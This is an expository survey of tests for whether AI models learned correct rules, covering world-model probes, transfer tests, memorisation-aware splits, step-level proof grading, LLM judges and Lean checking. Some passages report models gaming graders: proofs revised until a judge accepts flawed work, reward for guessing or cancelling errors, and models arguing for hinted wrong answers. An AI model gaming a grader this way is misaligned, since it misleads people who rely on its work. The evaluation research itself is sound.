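Many tasks involve a situation that changes step by step, such as a board position or a taxi's location. A model can keep no record of this situation and still pass the obvious test, which is whether its next move is legal.

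*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A better test comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which L* also uses to decide which beginnings of strings lead to the same state. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both. If they lead to different states, the shortest continuation that is possible after only one of them may be long, so looking one move ahead is not enough.

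Suppose a taxi can reach a corner by going east and then north, or north and then east. If a model allows "west, west, south" after the first route but not after the second, it has broken the requirement that routes to the same place allow the same next moves. The tester can detect this without knowing which answer is right. L* would use such differences to build an automaton, but here one is enough to reject the rule.

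Vafa and colleagues applied this test to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random walks. They counted a turn as allowed by a model if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

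| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Same continuations after two routes to the same state | Separating continuations found for two different states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, altered distances | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% |

The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, so anyone who only asked it for directions would have thought it was excellent.

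The same test works on language models and needs only their answers. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only one possible arrangement, the same one left by "A is in seat 1" and "C is in seat 3". A solver must therefore accept and reject the same further statements in both cases. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on this requirement.

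### Detours

A model that has learned an accurate map should be able to reroute after a wrong turn. To test this, the researchers replaced some of each model's turns with random legal ones that still left a possible route to the destination, and counted how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
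| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The model apparently failed on most of the trips that had a detour, even though its overall success rate fell only to 69%. The shortest routes in the training data averaged just under 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two thirds of trips of that length would have none.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the map of New York.

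### A good map and a lost taxi

The conclusion about the map was wrong for the random-walk model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of the intersections they checked, they could detect the taxi's presence from the model's activations at least 90% of the time.

The model also uses this information. The researchers edited the activations to represent a different intersection, one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that led from that intersection to the destination. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used random intersections.

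The errors came from the model's record of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. On long, unfamiliar trips, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. The model then proposes a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection. Vafa and colleagues' test trips made this kind of error more likely because they typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training.

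Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the test of continuations. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the activations after both routes showed the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, when the continuations took the taxi into areas unfamiliar to the model.

When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of detour trips that succeeded rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. That supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed.

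The original conclusion is much better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections from these models' activations, and almost none of the models' detour trips succeeded.

A failed Myhill–Nerode test therefore shows that the model as a whole does not follow the right rule on those inputs, but not which part of the model causes the failure. A developer who concluded that the random-walk model had no map might retrain it from scratch, when it mainly needs more training on long trips.

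### Learning a related task

A good rule often helps with more than the task it was learned from. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same orbits and also explained the forces behind them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this into a test. They train an existing model on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state, then look at how it answers for other inputs. For example, a model might have learned to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The new task might label "1" red and "11" blue. If the model sorts strings by the right states, it should also label "100" red, because that string has an odd number of 1s.

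The test repeats this with many random labellings and calculates two scores:

- *Respecting state*: how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer.
- *Distinguishing state*: how often two inputs in different states get different answers.

A model that gives every input the same answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so the tester needs both. Even a perfect model scores only about 1/2 on the second when there are two labels, because two states receive the same random label half the time.

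For orbits, the researchers trained a transformer on simulated planets until it could accurately predict their paths, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on the planet, but its predictions for other points were poor. They searched for a formula that fitted those predictions and found one that looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation. Different sets of solar systems also produced different formulas.

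Models of the board game Othello showed a similar weakness. They tended to treat two positions as alike if both had the same legal next moves, even when the boards differed.

### Objections to the transfer test

The orbit result may depend on how the researchers presented the positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so the model started with no information about which intervals were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the trained model had only partly learned which intervals were neighbors. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the token embeddings explained 86% of its variation, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, which is hard to calculate from such distorted positions.

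Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to make the models more stable. These models learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted them to the most recent positions, the models developed representations of force.

The reason is that Newton's law needs only two earlier positions. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

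If a planet moves from 10 to 12 along one axis in one time step, it would reach 14 in the next without any force. If a force changes that position by −0.5, it reaches 13.5 instead. A model that predicts this way has to calculate the acceleration, and therefore the force. A model given a long record of positions can fit a curve through them without calculating a force.

This explains the original result but doesn't overturn it, since the first model still lacked Newton's law. It also shows that the failure did not come from a general limit of transformers.

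A more serious difficulty is that a model can fail the transfer test even when the rule it learned is correct for its own task. Vafa and colleagues' simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet's path was an exact ellipse. A model that had learned Kepler's laws perfectly would predict every orbit in the task correctly but could still do badly when trained to predict forces. The test can show that a model lacks one particular rule, but the model may be using a different rule that is also correct.

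The further training adds another uncertainty because it changes the weights. A model might represent the force in a form that a few examples are not enough to bring out. But Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores on the test also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the same states. The score is therefore informative for a developer who plans to reuse a model in this way, whatever the cause of the score.

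The Othello result can also be interpreted in more than one way. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model represented intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but also had an accurate map of individual intersections. The grouping limited the damage from errors, because if the model confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal.

### Recalling solutions instead of working them out

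Testing on held-back puzzles is meant to detect whether a model has memorised answers. In 4×4 Sudoku this can fail, because about 13.6 million puzzles with a unique solution share the same 288 completed grids. If the tester splits the puzzles at random, practically every solution in the test set also appears in training. A model could then solve practically every test puzzle with the rule "find the training grid that fits the clues".

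Gao and Huang (2026), in *What must be built in?*, instead held back 58 of the 288 solution grids from training, along with every puzzle that leads to them. The lookup rule would fail on all of those puzzles, because no training grid fits their clues. For comparison, they tested new puzzles, matched for difficulty, whose solutions did occur in training.

Their main networks used spiking units, which communicate in pulses. At each step, one network filled in the cells that had only one candidate, and an ordinary program wrote those digits onto the board for the next step. The others had to produce the whole solution themselves.

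| Network | Solutions seen in training | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in one step at a time | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| Whole solution, recurrent | 90.5% | 55.8% |
| Whole solution, single pass | 67.1% | 50.9% |

Pure lookup would score 100% on seen solutions and 0% on new ones, so the recurrent network was partly looking up answers and partly generalizing. A version without spiking units showed the same pattern, scoring 99.7% on seen solutions and 73.2% on new ones.

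The researchers had made this mistake themselves in an earlier exploratory study, where they divided the data by puzzle. The recurrent network solved 91.3% of the test puzzles, compared with 55.4% for the single-pass network. On held-back solutions, the lead shrank from 36 points to 5. Most of the original lead, which had looked like strong evidence that recurrence helps a network reason, therefore came from better recall.

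The recurrent network was relying on the completed grids, not on nearly identical puzzles from training. Many test puzzles did have a near match in training, with the same solution and a few extra clues, but the network did just as well on test puzzles without one.

Each held-back grid was a training grid with its digits relabelled, so it was not entirely new. The 288 grids fall into 12 families, and grids in the same family differ only in how their digits are labelled. When Gao and Huang held back three whole families, the share of those grids that the recurrent network solved fell to 33.7%, while the step-by-step network still solved 98.5%.

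A split that looks stricter gave a misleading result. If grids that differ only by rearranging rows and columns also count as the same, only two types of grid remain. The researchers trained on one type and tested on the other, and the recurrent network scored 92.9%. But the test type allows only puzzles that take at most three steps, and its grids are easier in any case for networks that produce whole solutions. A tester who used only this split would have concluded that the network had learned to infer solutions. A tester has to keep training and test solutions separate and also check that the test solutions are as hard as the training ones.

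In 9×9 Sudoku there are far too many completed grids for a network to look them up, though it could still recall smaller patterns.

### Tests and the wrong rules they expose

| Test | What a correct rule must do | Wrong rule that fails | Other possible reason for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly finished puzzles | Solve them whenever it solves hard ones | Works only at the difficulty of the training puzzles | A random slip, if the model's output varies |
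| Extra steps after the solution | Leave the solution unchanged | Keeps altering finished answers | The model was never meant to run that long |
| Relabelled digits | Give the same solution, relabelled | Depends on particular digits | A random slip, as above |
| Two histories, one state | Allow the same continuations | Depends on the route taken | The map is right but the model's record of its position fails |
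| Detours | Continue correctly from any state | Works only along familiar routes | As above |
| A related task | Extend new examples according to the true states | Groups situations in some other way | A different correct rule, or a poor input format |
| Held-back solutions | Do as well as on familiar solutions | Looks up training solutions | The held-back puzzles are harder |

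## Checking written solutions step by step

When a model writes out its solution, a grader can check whether each step follows from the ones before it. The grader needs no access to the model, and the argument's validity does not depend on whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Take the equation 10 − (x + 3) = 2, whose solution is x = 5. An invented solution runs:

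1. 10 − x + 3 = 2
2. 10 − x = 2 + 3 = 5
3. x = 5

Line 1 is wrong because the minus sign also applies to the 3. Line 2 also wrongly moves the 3 across the equals sign without changing its sign. These two errors cancel whatever the numbers are, so a test made up of equations of this shape would never expose them. Without the brackets, the equation is 10 − x + 3 = 2 and only the second error applies. The method still gives 5, but the correct answer is now 11.

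A solver may also test a few cases instead of giving a proof. Suppose the task is to find the largest C for which a² + b² ≥ Cab holds for all positive a and b. A solver tries the pairs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), finds that (a² + b²)/ab is 2, 2.5 and about 3.33, and answers C = 2. The answer is correct, but the trials only show that C cannot be more than 2. The solution still needs to show that C = 2 works for every pair, which follows from (a − b)² ≥ 0.

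If a² + 2b² replaces a² + b², the pairs (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 2) give 3, 3, 3.67 and 4.5, so the same solver would answer 3. But the pair (3, 2) gives 2.83, and the true answer is 2√2, which is slightly smaller.

### IneqMath

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its IneqMath test has 200 new problems written by International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. In each problem, the model must find either the best constant in an inequality, as above, or the symbol (such as ≤ or >) that belongs between two expressions. This makes the answer easy to check, but the prompt also requires rigorous, logically sound steps.

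Five judges, each a language model with its own instructions, grade every solution. One checks the answer, and each of the other four looks for one kind of error. The calculation judge, for example, turns the arithmetic into Python code and runs it. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five.

| Judge | What it flags | Agreement with human labels | Share of solutions flagged (average of 29 models) |
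|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A wrong constant or symbol | 100% | 57.0% |
| Toy case | A general claim based on a few examples | 91% | 59.7% |
| Logical gap | A missing or unjustified step | 96% | 85.0% |
| Approximation | Using 1.414 for √2 where it affects the argument | 96% | 26.9% |
| Calculation | Wrong arithmetic | 71% | 6.8% |

Sheng and colleagues also tried a single judge that checked for everything at once, but its verdicts agreed poorly with people's. Of the five separate judges, the calculation judge is clearly the weakest. It flags so few solutions that its false alarms can have lowered the average score by at most 7 points, though it may also have missed errors.

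On average, the 29 models got 43.0% of answers right, but only 5.0% of their solutions had both a right answer and sound steps. Grok 3 mini had the largest drop, from 71.5% to 6.0%. Larger models got more answers right, but their steps were hardly any sounder.

Some of the low scores come from a limit of 10,000 tokens per solution. Under that limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7.0% of answers right, presumably because it ran out of tokens before finishing. With 30,000 tokens, it got 68.0% right, and 43.5% of its solutions were fully correct.

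### How far the gap has closed

The official IneqMath leaderboard has results for later models. The last column divides the fully correct solutions by the right answers.

| Model (release, token limit) | Right answers | Fully correct | Right answers with sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024, 10,000) | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 (April 2025, 40,000) | 72.0% | 37.0% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025, 40,000) | 73.0% | 9.5% | 13% |
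| Grok 4 (July 2025, 40,000) | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025, 30,000) | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |

OpenAI's models narrowed the gap from 54.5 points to 19.5 within a year. But better answers evidently do not guarantee sound steps, since the logical-gap judge flagged 86% of the solutions from Grok 4, which got more answers right than any other model on the leaderboard.

The leaderboard lists no model from 2026. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) comes closest to providing a comparison for one. It reports that GPT-5.5 scores 100% on the answers to AIME 2026, a high-school competition, and proves 18.1% of a set of research-level results in theoretical computer science. The second task is also far harder, so the difference does not measure rigour alone.

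Tests that grade whole proofs show rapid progress. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reported that no model scored above 30% on the six proof problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems with unpublished solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. ProofCouncil, a program that has several models work on and check each proof, solved nine. Between them, the five systems solved all ten.

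In First Proof's previous round, in June, the best system solved six problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed, and notes that a "correct" proof in October could still contain minor errors that are easy to fix. Even so, a model that proves seven out of ten research results is supporting its answers with real arguments, so the 5% average from 2025 does not represent the best current systems. Nobody has published a measurement of the current gap between correct answers and correct steps on a single set of problems.

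*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI solutions in the June round tended to work out the routine parts carefully and gloss over the hardest steps. Some solutions justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

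### Human experts

Researchers measure other graders against experts, but experts are slow and do not always agree. First Proof assigned two or three specialists to each solution and hid which system had written it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

For that reason, the October round scored proofs on a scale from −1 to 1, with negative scores for wrong proofs and zero for blank answers. If a right proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when it is more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and solved three.

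In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to Olympiad problems and had two experts mark 48 of the results from 0 to 7. The two gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. They disagreed mostly about how many points to deduct for a flaw. Earlier work cited in the paper found that graders in mathematics competitions agree about 90% of the time when they only have to say whether a solution is right or wrong.

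People can also miss an error altogether. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at First Proof's first set of problems and thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right. After outside mathematicians examined the proof, the company concluded that it was wrong (OpenAI, *First Proof submissions*, 2026).

### A language model as judge

A model can grade thousands of proofs, but with more errors than an expert. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on Olympiad proofs that experts had graded. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

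How far a user can trust a judge's acceptance of a proof depends on how many of the proofs it checks are flawed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs from First Proof's June round, and referees had found errors in 13 of them. Suppose a judge accepts 87.7% of correct proofs and rejects 87.7% of flawed ones. On average, it would accept 2.6 of the three correct proofs and 1.6 of the 13 flawed ones, so about 38% of the accepted proofs would be flawed. If seven in ten of the proofs it checked were correct, about 6% of the accepted proofs would be flawed.

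Naik and colleagues found two typical ways in which judges accept a flawed proof. Sometimes the judge repeats the faulty reasoning and accepts it. Other times it fills a gap with its own argument and grades the proof as if the writer had supplied it. One of their prompts makes use of this gap-filling by instructing the judge to repair the proof first, and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

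A strict prompt telling GPT-5.2 to check every step of a proof cut its balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model then rejected many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues got better results from a vote. They ran twelve checks on each proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted the proof only if at least eight checks approved it. This raised the accuracy of small models by up to 9.1%.

Other studies also find that judges are too generous. *QEDBench* (2026) singles out four judges that inflated the average score of university-level proofs by up to 0.18 to 0.36, depending on the judge. Human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91. *SnapJudge* (2026) paired research proofs in which reviewers had found a flaw with ones that reviewers had called correct. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the flawed proof as worse 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

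Error rates like these come from proofs that nobody had tuned to the grader. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes how a model that keeps revising a proof in response to a grader's comments can produce a deeply flawed proof that the grader accepts almost completely, because the revisions have removed the flaws the grader could notice.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions or as a reward in training. Labeling the steps in its training data by hand takes a lot of work, so some developers automate it. To label steps for Math-Shepherd, one of two process reward models in Ospanov and colleagues' experiments, a program had a language model continue each partial solution several times and counted how often the model reached the right final answer.

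This method measures whether a step is likely to lead to the correct answer, not whether the step is valid. In the equation above, a model with both bad habits would always get from the faulty first line to the correct answer, x = 5, so that line would get the best possible label. A valid step in a hard problem could get a poor label because the model rarely reaches the correct answer from there.

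*ProcessBench*, a 2024 test by Zheng and colleagues, measures whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a solution. Most existing process reward models did poorly on problems harder than the school and competition sets that developers usually train them on. General language models did better when simply asked to criticise the solution step by step. These results are two years old, so they are evidence of the method's typical weakness, not of how well today's best models perform.

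### What a proof checker settles

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is a program. A small checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, without relying on a judge's opinion. If the proof passes and contains no extra axioms and no "sorry" (Lean's keyword for a missing step), it proves the theorem as stated in Lean.

Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended claim. For example, the claim "if x² < x, then x < ½" is false for x = 0.9. But if the person translating it mistakenly declares x to be a whole number, no x meets the condition, so the claim has no exceptions and Lean accepts it.

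The check that a formal statement matches the original problem often comes late. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and 42% of them came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A valid Lean proof also does not show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0, the expression is 1 but this product is −1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had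 accepted it would think the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents a proof, both as a paper and in Lean, that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. A second estimate has a different formula and argument in the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and the theorem is still proved, because Lean has checked a proof of it. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma cannot rely on the Lean proof for it.

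One remedy is to formalise each step separately. *ProofGap* (2026) turns steps of written solutions into small Lean problems, so a failure points to a particular step. Someone still has to check that each formal step matches the text, though each comparison is smaller.

A Lean proof also doesn't show how the model found the argument or whether it would succeed on a variant. In First Proof's June round, three systems solved problem 2 by adapting its author's published proof of a similar problem, while no system made substantial progress on problem 4. Lean would treat an adapted proof the same as an original one. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. A checked proof establishes its own theorem, but measuring how often the model succeeds requires the full list of attempts.

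### Rewarding only the final answer

Many developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, because a program can check them easily. This rewards a solution whose errors cancel out as much as a sound one. It also rewards guessing. On IneqMath's symbol questions, a model that always chose the most common symbol would be rewarded 26% of the time. Constants are harder to guess, but a model can often find them by trying a few cases. On average, models got more constants right than symbols (47.4% against 39.0%), yet slightly fewer of their solutions to the constant problems were fully correct.

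Two experiments provide evidence that checking the steps matters. Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by a hint, and the models often wrote arguments for those answers. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze-solving models often found correct paths after invalid search steps. Neither experiment used ordinary mathematics training, and Anthropic rewarded wrong answers on purpose.

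The results on IneqMath are more mixed. DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely by rewarding right answers, and only 10% of R1's right answers on IneqMath had sound steps. But the share was 8% for GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. This suggests that rewarding right answers produced more of them without making the reasoning behind them much better or worse, though the two models differ in many other ways.

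In an earlier paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues directly compared rewarding models for final answers alone with giving them feedback on the steps. On school word problems, both methods produced about as many right answers, but with final-answer rewards, more of those answers came with faulty reasoning. Much of that difference disappeared when they used a separate model to score solutions, even if the scoring model had itself learned only from final answers. A likely reason is that sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones, so a model that learns to predict right answers also learns something about sound steps.

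The same reasoning suggests when answer-only training is safe. If a sound method succeeds on 90% of the training problems and a shortcut on 50%, the sound method earns more reward. If the shortcut also succeeds on 90%, as the two sign errors would on equations with brackets, both earn the same reward. Varied problems with answers that are hard to guess therefore reduce the risk, and adding equations without brackets would expose the sign errors. The progress of o3 and GPT-5 on IneqMath is consistent with this, but OpenAI has not published enough about their training to establish the cause.

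Developers can also reward individual steps during training. *QED-Nano* (2026) trains a small model to prove theorems, and its marking instructions give credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it. The model may learn to satisfy the judge that applies these instructions instead of writing valid proofs. Checking proofs with the proof checker Lean removes that risk for any problem that someone has stated correctly in Lean's language.
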